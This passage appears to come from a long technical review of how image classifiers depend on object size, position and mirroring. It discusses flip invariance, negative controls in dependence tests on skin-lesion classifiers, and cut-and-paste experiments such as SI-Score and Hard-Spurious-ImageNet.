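A network can be designed so that Condition 1 holds exactly. Bökman, Nordström and Kahl (2025), in *Flopping for FLOPs*, built networks in which half the internal features stay the same when the picture is mirrored and the other half change sign. Only the unchanged features reach the final layer, so mirroring can't change the scores. A large ConvNeXt network classified 82.6% of ImageNet pictures correctly with or without this constraint, and the constrained version needed about half as many calculations. For a small version, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 76.8%, although the researchers trained each network only once and didn't adjust the training settings. On such a network, the half test would measure only the asymmetry of the pictures. Using the average g has the same effect for any finished classifier, but requires scoring every picture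 twice.

Ordinary networks only approximate this symmetry. Bökman and Kahl (2023), in *Investigating how ReLU-networks encode symmetries*, examined the small patterns that a network's first layer detects. In a network trained on randomly flipped pictures, most patterns were roughly symmetric or had a mirrored counterpart. The match was closer in a second network trained to give the same output for a picture and its mirror image.

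Some common network architectures also treat left and right slightly differently. Many networks shrink the picture by applying a filter at every second pixel. If a row has eight pixels and the filter starts at the left edge, it is centred on pixels 1, 3, 5 and 7. In the mirrored picture, these positions hold pixels 8, 6, 4 and 2 of the original, so the network samples different places.

The remaining asymmetry can be large when there is little training data. *Encoding Involutory Invariances in Neural Networks* (2021) measures "flip violations", where a network treats a picture and its mirror image differently, on 165 photographs of 15 people's faces. Despite random flips in training, the rate was 14% on the training pictures and 31% on the validation pictures. A version with built-in symmetry had none. Random flips therefore don't guarantee invariance, though the dataset is too small to tell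 us much about networks trained on MS COCO.

Better accuracy after training with flips doesn't show that a network is mirror-invariant either. *How Much Data Are Augmentations Worth?* (2022) compares exactly mirror-invariant networks with ordinary ones trained on random flips. The ordinary networks did better with small and medium amounts of data, and the invariant ones caught up only as the amount of data grew. So random flips must help in some way other than by making the network invariant.

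Researchers often measure consistency by checking whether the predicted class stays the same, but this can miss changes in the score. *When Do Histology Foundation Models Need Geometric Test-Time Augmentation?* (2026) compares networks trained on microscope images of tissue with general-purpose networks, using rotated and mirrored versions of each image. On a similarity scale where 1 means that all versions have the same internal representation, the tissue networks averaged 0.953, the general-purpose networks 0.942, and a network with built-in symmetry 0.999. On one dataset, versions of the same image fell on both sides of a decision boundary for 9.9% of images with the tissue networks and 33.9% with the general-purpose ones. The tissue networks gave more consistent answers because their representations lay further from the boundary, even though rotation and mirroring changed them about as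 much as they changed those of the general-purpose networks.

The half test uses scores, so a classifier can classify every picture and its mirror image correctly and still fail. For example, a mouse that scores 0.95 on the right and 0.85 on the left counts as present in both cases, but its score depends on which side it is on.

### Flipping pictures to test image-text metrics

A recent study applies paired flips to programs that score how well a caption fits a picture. Agarwal, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Image-Text Metrics Respect Semantic Invariances?*, tested five such metrics, including CLIPScore, which compares the outputs of a CLIP network for picture and caption, and a judge based on GPT-5. They selected photographs with one prominent object from three collections, including MS COCO, and used simple captions of the form "There is a [object]." For each photograph they computed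 the relative change in score after a flip:

100 × (score after − score before) / score before.

They reported the median change with a 95% interval from 10,000 random resamples of the data. They tested for a difference with a paired t-test, or with a Wilcoxon test when the scores weren't approximately normal.

Turning the pictures upside down raised the median score by about 6% to 8%, with every interval above zero. When two captioning systems differed by 0.7% on average, turning a picture upside down reversed their order under CLIPScore about 28% of the time. Agarwal and colleagues report the same trend, slightly smaller, for left-right flips, but omit the figures for space.

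The left-right result is surprising. If photographs and their mirror images were equally likely, the median change would be zero, because every gain from flipping a picture would correspond to an equally likely loss from flipping its mirror image back. A consistent gain requires a metric that distinguishes mirrored photographs from originals and scores the mirrored ones higher. Text and other cues could distinguish them, but it is hard to see why five different metrics would score backward text higher. Some step in producing the flipped files, such as compressing them again, may instead affect the scores. Flipping each picture twice and saving it the same way would test this, since the content would be unchanged.

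A gain from mirroring also doesn't show a preference for one side, because the network term from the paired test is zero if mirroring raises the score equally for objects on the left and on the right. Testing whether a metric favours objects on the right requires recording each object's side and calculating D.

### Why vertical position is not an equally clean baseline

Neither condition in the proof carries over convincingly to top and bottom. Photographers rarely turn the camera upside down, so a photograph and its upside-down version are far from equally likely. Lin, Sun and colleagues note that the cues that distinguish left from right are potentially much subtler than those that show which way is up. Training with random left-right flips also does not make a network treat top and bottom alike.

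ML-GCN's score depends on whether the object is in the top or bottom half for 25 classes, but on whether it is in the left or right half for only one, with the same pictures, scores and test. If the classes were independent and both kinds of detection equally likely, a split at least this uneven would have a probability of less than one in a million. Differences in power don't explain the split either. For a given difference between two groups' mean scores, a test is most powerful when the groups are equally large, and left and right should be closer to equal than top and bottom, because objects such as kites are usually in the upper half.

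An earlier experiment gives reason to doubt that the random flips cause the contrast. *What Does CNN Shift Invariance Look Like?* (2020) reports that the features a network computes for a small image patch sometimes change less when the patch moves sideways than when it moves up or down. To test whether random flips were the cause, the researchers trained the network AlexNet with and without them for five epochs (passes through the training pictures). The two versions showed no significant difference, so the researchers concluded that the dataset or the network's design must be responsible. The training was short, and the experiment measured internal features rather than scores, but it suggests that left-right position might matter less than vertical position even in a network trained without flips.

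The paired test can't separate the effect of vertical position from confounders such as size, because turning a picture upside down also changes the object's orientation. A mirrored sheep still looks ordinary, but an upside-down sheep's score may fall just because the sheep is upside down. Isolating the effect of vertical position requires moving the sheep while keeping it upright.

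## Checking the tests on skin-lesion classifiers

Reimers, Penzel and colleagues checked the within-label tests on classifiers that diagnose skin lesions from close-up photographs. They used four features that, like left-right position, should hardly matter to a classifier. They also tested two measures of lesion shape and the area of coloured calibration patches, which lie beside some lesions and have no medical meaning.

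### Why the method needs negative controls

Nobody knows which features a large network uses, so there are no right answers to compare the results with. Besides the box and the cross, Reimers tried the method on another small problem with known answers. The pictures have 8 by 8 random pixels, and the task is to estimate how much the pixels vary. One predictor computes the standard deviation directly, so it uses the spread of the pixels and ignores their mean. Another receives the correct answer and ignores the picture. Reimers concludes that the method works for such simple predictors, but this is weak evidence that it works for large networks and real photographs.

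Negative controls can at least show whether the method raises false alarms on real data. In *Negative controls and how to use them*, a guide for epidemiologists, Bots, Schultze and colleagues (2026) say that a control standing in for a suspected cause must have no causal link to the outcome and must share the sources of bias that could distort the relation being tested. For a test of lesion size, the outcome is the classifier's score, and the sources of bias include the camera, the clinic and the exact diagnosis.

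The 2021 study covers 23 classifier outputs. Nine are scores for melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, and six are scores for seborrheic keratosis, a harmless growth. These 15 outputs combine three network designs with several ways of pooling scores over altered copies of each picture. The other eight are the class scores of one ensemble of five networks. The outputs are therefore far from independent. For most features, the researchers used HAM10000, a set of 10,015 lesion photographs that was also part of the ensemble's training data.

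They chose these four controls:

- **Orientation:** the angle between the lesion's long axis and the horizontal edge of the picture.
- **Random symmetry:** how well the lesion's outline matches its mirror image across a random axis, multiplied by the same measure for the perpendicular axis.
- **Image number:** the picture's position in the ISIC archive, a public collection of lesion photographs.
- **Digit class:** the answer that a classifier of handwritten digits gives for the lesion's outline.

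The table gives the number of outputs, out of 23, for which each test detected a dependence at the 0.01 level. The last column counts the outputs for which at least two of the three tests detected one.

| Feature | Partial correlation | FCIT | HSIC | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orientation | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Random symmetry | 0 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Image number | 1 | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| Digit class | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
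| Asymmetry | 9 | 10 | 14 | 9 |
| Border | 13 | 11 | 16 | 15 |
| Dermoscopic structures | 4 | 0 | 20 | 4 |
| Area of coloured patches | 15 | 22 | 23 | 22 |

The paper reports 2 majority alarms in 92 for the controls, both for the image number. Its detailed results contain a third, for random symmetry and the ensemble's "vascular lesion" output. Reimers later extended the study to 32 outputs and found 4 majority alarms in 128, two for the image number and two for random symmetry.

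A test with a false alarm rate of 1% would produce about one alarm in 92. Partial correlation produced one, FCIT four and HSIC twelve. The majority vote removed most of HSIC's alarms because the other tests rarely produced the same ones.

### What the controls can reveal

The results for orientation are evidence against a gross failure, such as a test that reports dependence between almost any two quantities, but they don't establish a false alarm rate of 1%. Even if the 23 outputs were independent, finding no alarms would be compatible with a rate of up to 12%, at 95% confidence.

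Orientation can't reveal confounding, because it probably has little in common with the features the classifiers use. A confounder such as the camera could make lesion size and the classifier's score vary together while leaving orientation unrelated to both. Penning de Vries and Groenwold (*Negative controls*, 2023) warn that a control may miss the bias it is meant to detect or respond to a different one.

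The image number comes closer to meeting the second condition of Bots and colleagues. Pictures from the same source have consecutive numbers, and sources can differ in their cameras and patients. The number doesn't appear in the picture, so no network can use it, yet all three tests detected a dependence for the ensemble's melanoma output. This dependence may well be real, because a picture's source could affect both its number and its score. If so, the tests were correct, but it would still be wrong to conclude that the classifier uses the image number.

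Random symmetry has a different problem, because a round lesion is symmetric about every axis, so even its symmetry about a random axis gives some information about its shape. In Reimers's extended results, HSIC detected a dependence on random symmetry for 7 of 12 melanoma outputs and none of the 12 seborrheic keratosis outputs. The melanoma outputs also depend on the asymmetry feature, while the seborrheic keratosis outputs don't. Some of these "false alarms" may therefore be correct detections of information about shape.

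A stricter control would be a feature that the classifier cannot see but that is strongly related to one it could use. With street photographs, for example, a researcher could cut a strip from each picture and classify only the rest. The size of the people in the strip would vary with camera distance, as the size of a bus does, but the classifier would never see those people. If the "bus" score depended on their size, that would reveal confounding.

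None of these controls measures how often the tests miss a real dependence. Reimers, Penzel and colleagues didn't check this, because there is no agreement on which features a network must use. When a bias might hide real effects, Bots and colleagues recommend positive controls, which are cases where the effect is known to exist. For image classifiers, a researcher could train a network on pictures with a planted cue and see whether the tests detect it.

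### Measuring shape without size

Asymmetry and border come from the ABCD rule, which dermatologists use to distinguish melanomas from ordinary moles. To measure asymmetry, the researchers mirrored each lesion's outline across axes at one-degree steps. They counted an axis as a symmetry axis if the outline and its mirror image overlapped over more than 90% of their combined area. The asymmetry feature is the largest number of perpendicular symmetry axes: zero, one or two.

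Dermatologists score the border by dividing it into eight segments and counting those that end abruptly. The researchers instead measured how irregular the outline is:

border = 4πA / P²,

where A is the lesion's area and P its perimeter. The value is 1 for a circle, 0.79 for a square and 0.50 for a rectangle four times as long as it is wide. If a lesion doubles in width and height, A and P² both become four times as large, so the ratio stays the same.

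Perimeter would be a poor measure of irregularity, because a large smooth lesion can have a longer border than a small ragged one. If the score depended on perimeter, nobody could tell whether size or irregularity was responsible. A ratio that doesn't change with scale avoids this problem. For the same reason, length divided by width is a better feature than length in a study of elongated objects in everyday photographs.

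Still, a ratio that doesn't change when a lesion is enlarged can be correlated with size across lesions. For example, lesions might become more irregular as they grow. Even a weak correlation matters with 10,000 pictures, because a standard test at the 0.01 level detects a correlation of 0.03 about two times in three. Someone who needs to exclude size should therefore check whether the ratio is related to area within each label and, if it is, condition on area too.

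By majority vote, asymmetry and border were relevant to all nine melanoma outputs and to none of the six seborrheic keratosis outputs. This fits the purpose of the ABCD rule, which is to help recognize melanoma. For the ensemble, border was relevant to six of eight outputs and asymmetry was relevant to none.

The contrast is encouraging, but it depends on which label the tests condition on. HAM10000 contains seven diagnoses. If the label is only "melanoma" or "not melanoma", the second group includes both moles and other cancers. Suppose these other cancers have more irregular borders than the moles, and a network gives them higher melanoma scores because of their colour. Border and score would then be dependent among the non-melanomas even if the network did not use the border. Conditioning on the full diagnosis would remove this confounder.

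### The area of coloured patches

More than 9,000 of the first 10,000 pictures in the ISIC archive come from a study of moles in children. Many show large coloured patches next to the mole. Every picture with a patch shows a benign lesion, so a network could learn to treat patches as a sign that a lesion is harmless.

Reimers, Penzel and colleagues tested whether the classifiers' outputs depended on the size, measured as area, of the patches in these 10,000 pictures. The patches should not affect the diagnosis at all, but their area was relevant to 22 of the 23 outputs. For the other, a seborrheic keratosis output, only HSIC detected a dependence.

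In the extended study, patch area was relevant to 29 of 32 outputs. The three exceptions were the ensemble's scores for moles, basal cell carcinoma and actinic keratosis. All three had been positive in 2021, and the one exception from that year was now positive, so the verdict changed for 4 of the original 23 outputs. Reimers doesn't explain the changes. For the three ensemble outputs, only the HSIC result had changed, and HSIC used a random subset of 1,000 pictures, so a different subset could explain those three changes. Repeating the test on several subsets would show how stable the verdicts are.

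The tests may have detected the presence of a patch rather than its size, because many pictures have no patch and so have a patch area of zero. Testing only pictures with patches would distinguish between these explanations. Patches also indicate where a picture comes from, so a network could be responding to something else about the children's pictures, such as the lighting or the skin.

Nauta, Walsh and colleagues (2021), in *Uncovering and Correcting Shortcut Learning in Machine Learning Models*, addressed the second question by editing pictures from the same archive. They trained a network on a set in which 46% of the benign pictures and none of the malignant ones had patches. When they replaced the patches in benign test pictures with artificial skin, the network's prediction changed from "benign" to "malignant" for 21.1% of the pictures.

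They also inserted patches into 361 pictures of malignant lesions, and the share that the network recognised as malignant fell from 88.6% to 19.1%. Filling the same areas with artificial skin didn't cause similarly large drops in the score, so the patches themselves caused the fall.

Part of this drop may be a reaction to an unfamiliar object. Nauta and colleagues trained a second network on pictures without patches, so it couldn't have learned that patches indicate a benign lesion. It also recognised fewer malignant lesions after they inserted patches, 51.2% instead of 83.9%. But removing patches from benign pictures changed only 0.6% of its predictions to "malignant", compared with 21.1% for the first network. That difference is strong evidence that the first network had learned to use patches. Reimers, Penzel and colleagues tested different networks, but this evidence makes their interpretation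 much more plausible.

### Why the tests disagreed

The tests disagreed most about dermoscopic structures, small patterns such as streaks and globules that dermatologists look for under magnification. The feature is the number of types present, from zero to five, and the researchers measured it on a separate set of 2,594 pictures. Partial correlation detected a dependence for 4 outputs, HSIC for 20, and FCIT for none.

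Reimers, Penzel and colleagues interpret this to mean that lesions with many different structures are harder to classify, but that the structures don't indicate any particular class. The scores would then vary more without shifting in one direction, which HSIC can detect but the other two tests can't.

This reading can be checked by testing melanomas and harmless lesions separately. Scores lie between 0 and 1, and a good classifier gives most melanomas a high score and most harmless lesions a low one. Greater uncertainty should therefore lower the average score among melanomas and raise it among harmless lesions.

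Another possibility is that HSIC raised false alarms because the number of structures and the score both vary more among melanomas than among other lesions, as in the earlier example of buses and mice with different spreads. HSIC's alarm rate was only 13% on the controls, compared with 87% for structures, but the controls used different pictures and may not have had the same differences in spread.

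Unequal variance also affects partial correlation. *Conditional Independence Testing with Heteroskedastic Data and Applications to Causal Discovery* (2023) adapts the test to cases where an expert knows what the variance depends on. In simulations of causal discovery, the adapted test did better than the standard one when the variance changed and equally well when it was constant. If the variance depends only on the label, dividing each deviation by the standard deviation for its label is a simple correction.

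The tests also gave different results for the patient's age. Partial correlation found it relevant to 20 outputs, HSIC to 21 and FCIT to only 4. When FCIT detects so few dependencies, a majority vote among the three tests will usually find a feature relevant only if both of the others do.

How researchers measure a feature can matter as much as which test they choose. In the extended study, colour was relevant to 7 of the 32 outputs when measured by counting how many of six narrowly defined colours appear in a lesion. The number rose to 20 when the six colours were defined more broadly, and was 24 with a measure of colour range that includes brightness and saturation. Similarly, a negative result for one measure of size, such as bounding-box area, would leave other measures untested.

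### Repeating the tests during training

Penzel and colleagues applied the tests throughout training, starting with an artificial task. Each example had 100 input numbers, but only the signs of the first and last determined the class. At the start of training, the majority vote of conditional HSIC, RCoT and CMIknn identified 26 of the 100 inputs as relevant. After 45 passes through the data, it identified two, the number expected if the network had learned the rule.

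The early result also shows how much the tests can miss. A network with random starting weights normally uses every input a little, so the correct number at the start was probably close to 100, but the tests detected about a quarter of these weak influences in a sample of 1,000 examples.

On a second task, distinguishing handwritten threes from eights, CMIknn found almost all of 20 features relevant throughout training, while the other two tests found fewer. The features were distances between the picture and 20 average images of digits and clothes. Such distances can share information, so CMIknn may have detected real but indirect relations. Penzel and colleagues consider its result a failure, but the other two tests' disagreement with CMIknn doesn't show that it was wrong.

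They trained two copies of the network EfficientNet-B0 to distinguish melanomas from moles, using more than 33,000 pictures split between training, validation and testing. One copy started from random weights. The other had already been trained to classify everyday objects in ImageNet, and they fine-tuned it on the lesions. After every training batch, they tested the same 12 features as in the 2021 study.

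Before either network had trained on lesions, the tests detected no dependence on any feature in the randomly initialised one, while the pre-trained one already depended on a quarter of the features. The pre-trained network showed some response to coloured patches, although it could not yet have learned that patches go with benign lesions. A detected dependence therefore doesn't by itself show that a network has learned an association from its training labels.

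After about 200 batches, both networks depended on roughly 60% of the features. Both used colour and, especially towards the end, all four features that the researchers regard as sources of bias: age, sex, skin colour and patches. Among the other medical features, the pre-trained network relied more on the border, while the one trained from scratch used dermoscopic structures. A second run from scratch gave very similar results, so the difference between the networks is less likely to be due to chance. Penzel and colleagues conclude that pre-training seems to have kept the network from learning a feature that dermatologists consider useful.

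In separate training runs, pre-trained copies of the network had an average accuracy of 82.9% over the two classes, compared with 78.5% for copies trained from scratch. The pre-trained networks were therefore more accurate, although they made less use of the dermoscopic structures.

The negative controls did worse than in 2021. Both networks depended on the image number, which Penzel and colleagues attribute to differences between the collections that make up the archive. In the second run from scratch, the score also depended on the lesion's orientation, the only control with no alarms in the earlier study. Penzel and colleagues suspect another bias in the data, such as differences in how lesions were photographed across collections. A feature that served as a negative control on HAM10000 may therefore not be one on the full archive.

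## Experiments that move and resize objects

Tests on existing photographs are vulnerable to whatever made the objects large or small in the first place. An experiment avoids this problem by changing an object's size or position and running the classifier again. Researchers usually follow four steps:

1. Cut the object out of its photograph, along its mask or bounding box.
2. Fill the hole that it leaves, or choose another photograph as the background.
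3. Resize the object and paste it at the chosen place.
4. Compare the classifier's scores or answers for the different sizes and places.

Moving or resizing an object is an intervention, which causal notation distinguishes from observation. P(S | X = 10%, Y = bus) is the distribution of scores among photographs in which the bus covers 10% of the picture. P(S | do(X = 10%), Y = bus) is the distribution that would result if someone made every bus cover 10%, so that camera distance no longer affected its area. Penzel and Denzler justify intervening by citing the causal hierarchy theorem, according to which observational data alone almost never determine the effects of interventions.

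The notation doesn't specify how the bus comes to cover 10%. Pasting in a larger bus hides part of the street, while cropping the photograph around the bus removes the outer parts of the street and enlarges the rest. These edits can change the score differently, so an effect of size always refers to a particular way of changing the size.

### How networks sense position

It may seem odd that a convolutional network responds to position at all. Its layers slide the same small filters over the whole picture, so when an object moves, the filter responses should simply move with it. The picture's border breaks this symmetry. Most convolutional networks surround the input of each layer with zeros, so that the output doesn't shrink. For example, take a row of five equally bright pixels, each with the value 1, and a filter that adds up three neighbours. With a zero at either end, the filter gives

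2, 3, 3, 3, 2,

and applying it again gives

5, 8, 9, 8, 5.

The pixels are identical, but the result now depends on their distance from the border. With an asymmetric filter, the results at the left and right ends would differ too.

In *How Much Position Information Do Convolutional Neural Networks Encode?*, Islam, Jia and Bruce (2020) trained a small read-out network to predict each pixel's position from the internal features of networks trained on ImageNet. The rank correlation between predicted and true horizontal position was 0.93 for ResNet-152 and 0.74 for VGG16, but only 0.01 when they gave the read-out network the picture itself. When they removed the zero padding from VGG16, the correlation fell to 0.38. They kept the weights VGG16 had learned with padding, so part of this fall may reflect general damage to the network. A follow-up paper, *Position, Padding and Predictions* (Islam,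 Kowal and colleagues, 2021), concludes that zero padding makes networks encode position and that a lack of padding prevents it.

Even without padding, a network can respond less to objects at the border. In the row of five pixels, the middle pixel contributes to three sums of three neighbours, but each end pixel contributes to only one.

Many networks average each feature over the whole picture before the final layer. *Global Pooling, More than Meets the Eye* (2021) reports that information about position survives this step because the network encodes it channel by channel. For instance, if one feature responds more strongly on the left and another on the right, their averages still indicate which side the object is on.

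Downsampling can make a network treat left and right slightly differently, and it also makes the network sensitive to shifts of a single pixel. *What Does CNN Shift Invariance Look Like?* found a grid pattern in how the features of standard networks changed as an object moved across the picture. Versions of these networks that blur their features before downsampling showed little or none of this pattern, but their features were no more stable over large shifts.

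Vision transformers are given position more directly. They divide the image into patches and compute how much information each patch should take from every other patch. This computation ignores the order of the patches, so the network adds to each patch a position code, a list of numbers that depends on the patch's location. Position is therefore available from the first layer, even if the trained network doesn't use it.

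### Information that may not reach the output

*What Does CNN Shift Invariance Look Like?* cut 200 objects out of MS COCO photographs and pasted each one onto a white background at every pixel position. This gave 10,000 pictures per object when the object was 125 pixels wide and the picture 224 pixels wide. The study then trained linear classifiers to predict from a network's features which side of the picture the object was on. With features from AlexNet's first fully connected layer, the classifiers were 99.9% accurate for left against right and 89.8% accurate for top against bottom.

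These figures measure how easily position can be read from the features, but not how much it affects the score. Left-right accuracy was 98.4% even with AlexNet's last layer, which contains the raw outputs for 1,000 classes. A linear classifier can combine tiny differences in many of these outputs. If the "lampshade" output is always slightly higher when a zebra is on the left, that output reveals the zebra's side, though the "zebra" score may hardly change. Each linear classifier was also trained and tested on copies of the same object, which makes its task easier.

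Networks can also fail to use helpful information. *How Far Is Too Far?* (Bersch, Tran and Roig, 2026) studied a vision transformer's errors on pictures with pasted objects. In some of these errors, many individual patches indicated the right class, and in 98.7% of such cases that class was among the network's top five answers.

### SI-Score

Djolonga, Yung and colleagues (2020), in *On Robustness and Transferability of Convolutional Neural Networks*, created SI-Score, a set of 611,608 pictures, to measure effects on classifiers' answers. They pasted 614 objects from 62 classes onto 867 backgrounds that had no prominent objects of their own. For the size experiment, they centred each object and varied its size from 1% to 100% of the picture in one-point steps. For the position experiment, they kept each object at 20% of the picture and moved its centre over a 21-by-21 grid. Because the pictures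 reuse the same 614 objects, the results are less certain than they would be with 611,608 independent pictures.

Accuracy varied less across sizes and positions for networks trained on more pictures, and less for a larger network than for a smaller one. The improvement was greatest for objects that covered 10% to 20% of the picture. At the outermost grid points, the frame cuts off up to three quarters of the object. This cropping could lower accuracy even if position had no effect, but Djolonga and colleagues found similar results after excluding objects less than 50% or 75% visible.

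Yung, Romijnders and colleagues (2021) used the same method in *SI-Score* to compare kinds of network. When objects were near the edges of the image, vision transformers kept more of their accuracy than convolutional networks with similar accuracy on ImageNet. The paper suggests this might be because the transformers have no zero padding. But the networks also differed in other ways, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of padding.

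The paper also compares two versions of the network ResNet-50 that normalise their internal values differently. The version with group normalisation was better at recognising small objects, while the one with batch normalisation was better when the object covered at least 40% of the picture. Two classifiers can therefore respond differently to size even if a single accuracy figure doesn't show it.

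Some dependence on size may come from how researchers prepare images. In training, they often take a random crop and enlarge it to a standard size. If the crop contains half the image and the whole object, the object's share of the image doubles. In testing, they typically take a fixed crop from the centre, so objects appear at different sizes than in training. Djolonga and colleagues found that choosing the best input resolution for testing significantly raised accuracy in most cases on two difficult datasets, ImageNet-A and ObjectNet.

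### Objects pasted into ImageNet scenes

SI-Score uses plain backgrounds, but an ordinary photograph of a small object also contains other things that can affect the classifier's prediction. Fatima and colleagues studied this with ImageNet pictures. They first calculated centre and size scores for every class. Objects in most classes are highly centred, and the objects' bounding boxes cover about half the picture on average. "Toyshop" scores highest on both measures, "volleyball" lowest on centring and "balance beam" lowest on size.

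They then erased the objects and measured how often ConvNeXt-Base still named the right class. It did so somewhat more often for classes with small or off-centre objects, which they interpret as greater reliance on the background. The correlation is weak, and it could arise even if the network used backgrounds in the same way for every class, because erasing a small object leaves much more of the photograph intact than erasing one that fills the frame.

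The main experiment gives stronger evidence. It uses a dataset called Hard-Spurious-ImageNet. To build it, the researchers cropped each object along its bounding box, resized the crop to 56, 84 or 112 pixels a side, and pasted it in the centre or the top right corner of one of the emptied backgrounds, either the object's own or a random one. The crops cover 1/16, 9/64 and 1/4 of a 224 by 224 pixel picture. The table gives the accuracy of a ResNet-50 that was trained without augmentation and classified 76.13% of ordinary ImageNet pictures correctly.

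| Object size | Own background, centre | Own background, corner | Random background, centre | Random background, corner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 56 pixels | 38.62% | 32.53% | 8.71% | 7.03% |
| 84 pixels | 56.46% | 52.47% | 28.44% | 27.37% |
| 112 pixels | 65.87% | 64.16% | 46.58% | 46.57% |

Accuracy depended far more on the object's size than on its position. Shrinking the object from 112 to 56 pixels lowered accuracy by at least 27 percentage points, whereas moving it to the corner never lowered it by more than about 6. The test set has 50,000 pictures for each combination, so an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of about 0.2 points. The 1.68-point difference between centre and corner for small objects on random backgrounds is therefore unlikely to be due to chance.

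At 112 pixels, the accuracies on random backgrounds were almost identical, but equal averages don't establish invariance, and the experiment used only one corner.

The background matters more when the object is small. Replacing an object's own background with a random one caused a 19-point drop for central objects of 112 pixels and a 30-point drop for those of 56 pixels. One reason may be that the background fills 94% of the picture around the smaller object, compared with 75% around the larger one. An effect of size in this experiment therefore reflects both weaker evidence for the object and more evidence for something else.

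### When position matters more

Other networks were more sensitive to position. The table compares their accuracies on random backgrounds.

| Network | Ordinary pictures | 112 pixels, centre | 112 pixels, corner | 56 pixels, centre | 56 pixels, corner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, no augmentation | 76.13% | 46.58% | 46.57% | 8.71% | 7.03% |
| ResNet-50, strong augmentation | 80.33% | 45.12% | 36.40% | 13.19% | 4.49% |
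| ViT-Base | 81.92% | 46.43% | 47.93% | 7.15% | 5.57% |
| MViTv2-small | 83.77% | 48.00% | 37.81% | 5.41% | 1.38% |
| Hiera-Base | 84.48% | 47.26% | 37.82% | 4.61% | 1.31% |
| ConvNeXt-Base | 85.86% | 67.43% | 60.92% | 20.15% | 14.98% |

Strong augmentation, which randomly alters training pictures, made ResNet-50 more accurate on ordinary pictures but less accurate for objects in the corner of a random background. At 112 pixels, the accuracy gap between centre and corner grew from almost nothing to 8.7 points. Fatima and colleagues suggest that standard augmentation may emphasise misleading background features.

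One of the augmentations, CutMix, pastes a rectangle from one picture into another and mixes their labels in proportion to area. A network trained this way learns to give a pasted object covering a quarter of the picture only about a quarter of the total score. This could make small pasted objects on foreign backgrounds harder to recognise, but it wouldn't explain why recognition worsened more in the corner than in the centre.

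Position also mattered more when the backgrounds were especially misleading. In a second version of the dataset, Fatima and colleagues pasted nine breeds of dog and a box turtle onto backgrounds from classes such as "snorkel" and "bobsled", which a network can often recognise from the scene alone. With 112-pixel objects on these backgrounds, ConvNeXt-Base's accuracy fell from 45.4% in the centre to 17.0% in the corner. On the objects' own backgrounds, it fell only from 83.2% to 79.8%.

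### Training on the pasted pictures

Fatima and colleagues also tested two methods for reducing a network's reliance on background. They divided the pictures into three levels of difficulty. Hard pictures had objects of 56 or 84 pixels on random backgrounds, and easy ones had objects of 84 or 112 pixels on their own backgrounds. All other combinations were medium. The training set had 400 pictures per class, of which 320 were easy.

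| Method | Easy | Medium | Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 65.39% | 48.50% | 16.54% | 43.48% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 74.84% | 66.67% | 57.56% | 65.94% |
| Just Train Twice | 60.90% | 53.09% | 46.49% | 53.50% |
| Deep Feature Reweighting | 72.47% | 65.65% | 59.79% | 65.97% |

Just Train Twice repeats the training pictures that a first network got wrong, and it did worse than ordinary fine-tuning at every level. Deep Feature Reweighting retrains only the last layer, with equal numbers of pictures from each group. It gained about 2 points on hard pictures but lost accuracy on the others.

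Ordinary fine-tuning with equal numbers of pictures from each group did better than either method. Its accuracies average 62.2% on hard pictures and 75.1% on easy ones. For 56-pixel objects on random backgrounds, the difference in accuracy between centre and corner almost disappeared (54.56% and 54.45%).

These gains were all measured on pasted pictures. Each training picture contains a rectangular crop whose edges may be visible, and the label always describes the crop's contents. Fine-tuning could therefore have taught the network to look for a pasted rectangle rather than to recognise small objects better. Testing the fine-tuned network on unedited photographs of small objects would help distinguish these possibilities.

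### Models that connect pictures and text

Chew and colleagues used two methods to measure how object position affects CLIP-family networks. The first used real photographs of an object on, beside or under a table, chair or armchair. The network had to choose the description that named both objects. All 17 networks were more accurate, by 17.5 to 56 percentage points, when the smaller object was on top of the furniture and therefore near the centre of the picture.

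The next experiment used a single small object of fixed size, pasted in the centre or at the edge of a seven-by-seven grid on a textured background. Four of the networks had an average gap of only 3.45 points, compared with 36.3 points on the photographs.

The tasks differ too much for the ratio of these gaps to measure confounding. Putting an object under a table changes its size and surroundings as well as its position, and the networks had to recognise two objects in the photographs but only one on the grid. Accuracy in the centre of the grid was also only 25.5%, so it had less room to fall.

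Chew and colleagues traced the problem to how these networks combine information from different patches. The final summary gives most weight to the centre, even when other parts of the network contain information about objects near the edge. Redistributing the weights in the four networks raised accuracy for off-centre objects in the photographs by 8.9 points on average, but it hardly changed the gap between centre and edge on the grid.

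*CIVET* (2025) reports a similar weakness with small objects in vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures. In most cases, making an object smaller made the models worse at identifying its properties or position. For synthetic objects, doubling the picture's width from 336 to 672 pixels improved performance, but doubling it again made no significant difference.

### Gradual changes to a single picture

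Penzel and Denzler, who belong to the group behind the 2020 tests, summarise the effect of a gradual change to one picture in a single number. For each step of the change, they estimate the slope of the score and take its absolute value. Their measure is the average over n steps:

E = (1/n) Σ |dS/dX|.

The method works for any property that can change gradually, including size, though they did not apply it to size. Suppose a goldfish covers 5%, 10%, 15%, 20% and 25% of the picture and gets scores of 0.3, 0.6, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.7. The estimated slopes are 0.3, 0.25, 0.1, −0.05 and −0.1 per step, and the average of their absolute values is 0.16. Taking absolute values prevents a later fall in the score from cancelling an earlier rise.

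The measure can also be large when the score jumps up and down, so the test compares it with values for the same scores in random order. A steady rise has smaller jumps between neighbouring steps than most random orders, so the test looks for unusually low values as well as unusually high ones. Five sizes are too few for the test's significance level of 0.01. Reversing the scores gives the same value, so the p-value can't be lower than 2/120.

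If a network is unmodified and has no randomness, any difference between two scores is a real effect of the edit on that picture. The test is needed only to distinguish a systematic response to size from erratic jumps, such as those that occur when a picture moves by a few pixels.

Penzel and Denzler tested their method on classifiers that distinguish cats from dogs. Two of the networks were trained on pictures in which fur colour was strongly associated with the animal. Changing the fur from light to dark reversed the predictions of these two networks, but not those of a network trained on unbiased pictures. Penzel and Denzler also photographed three toy animals on a turntable from different angles. CLIP's score for the correct animal was highest from the side and lowest from the front and back. One could study size and position in the same way, by moving a real object or a camera, although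 moving the camera would also change the background.

### What else an edit changes

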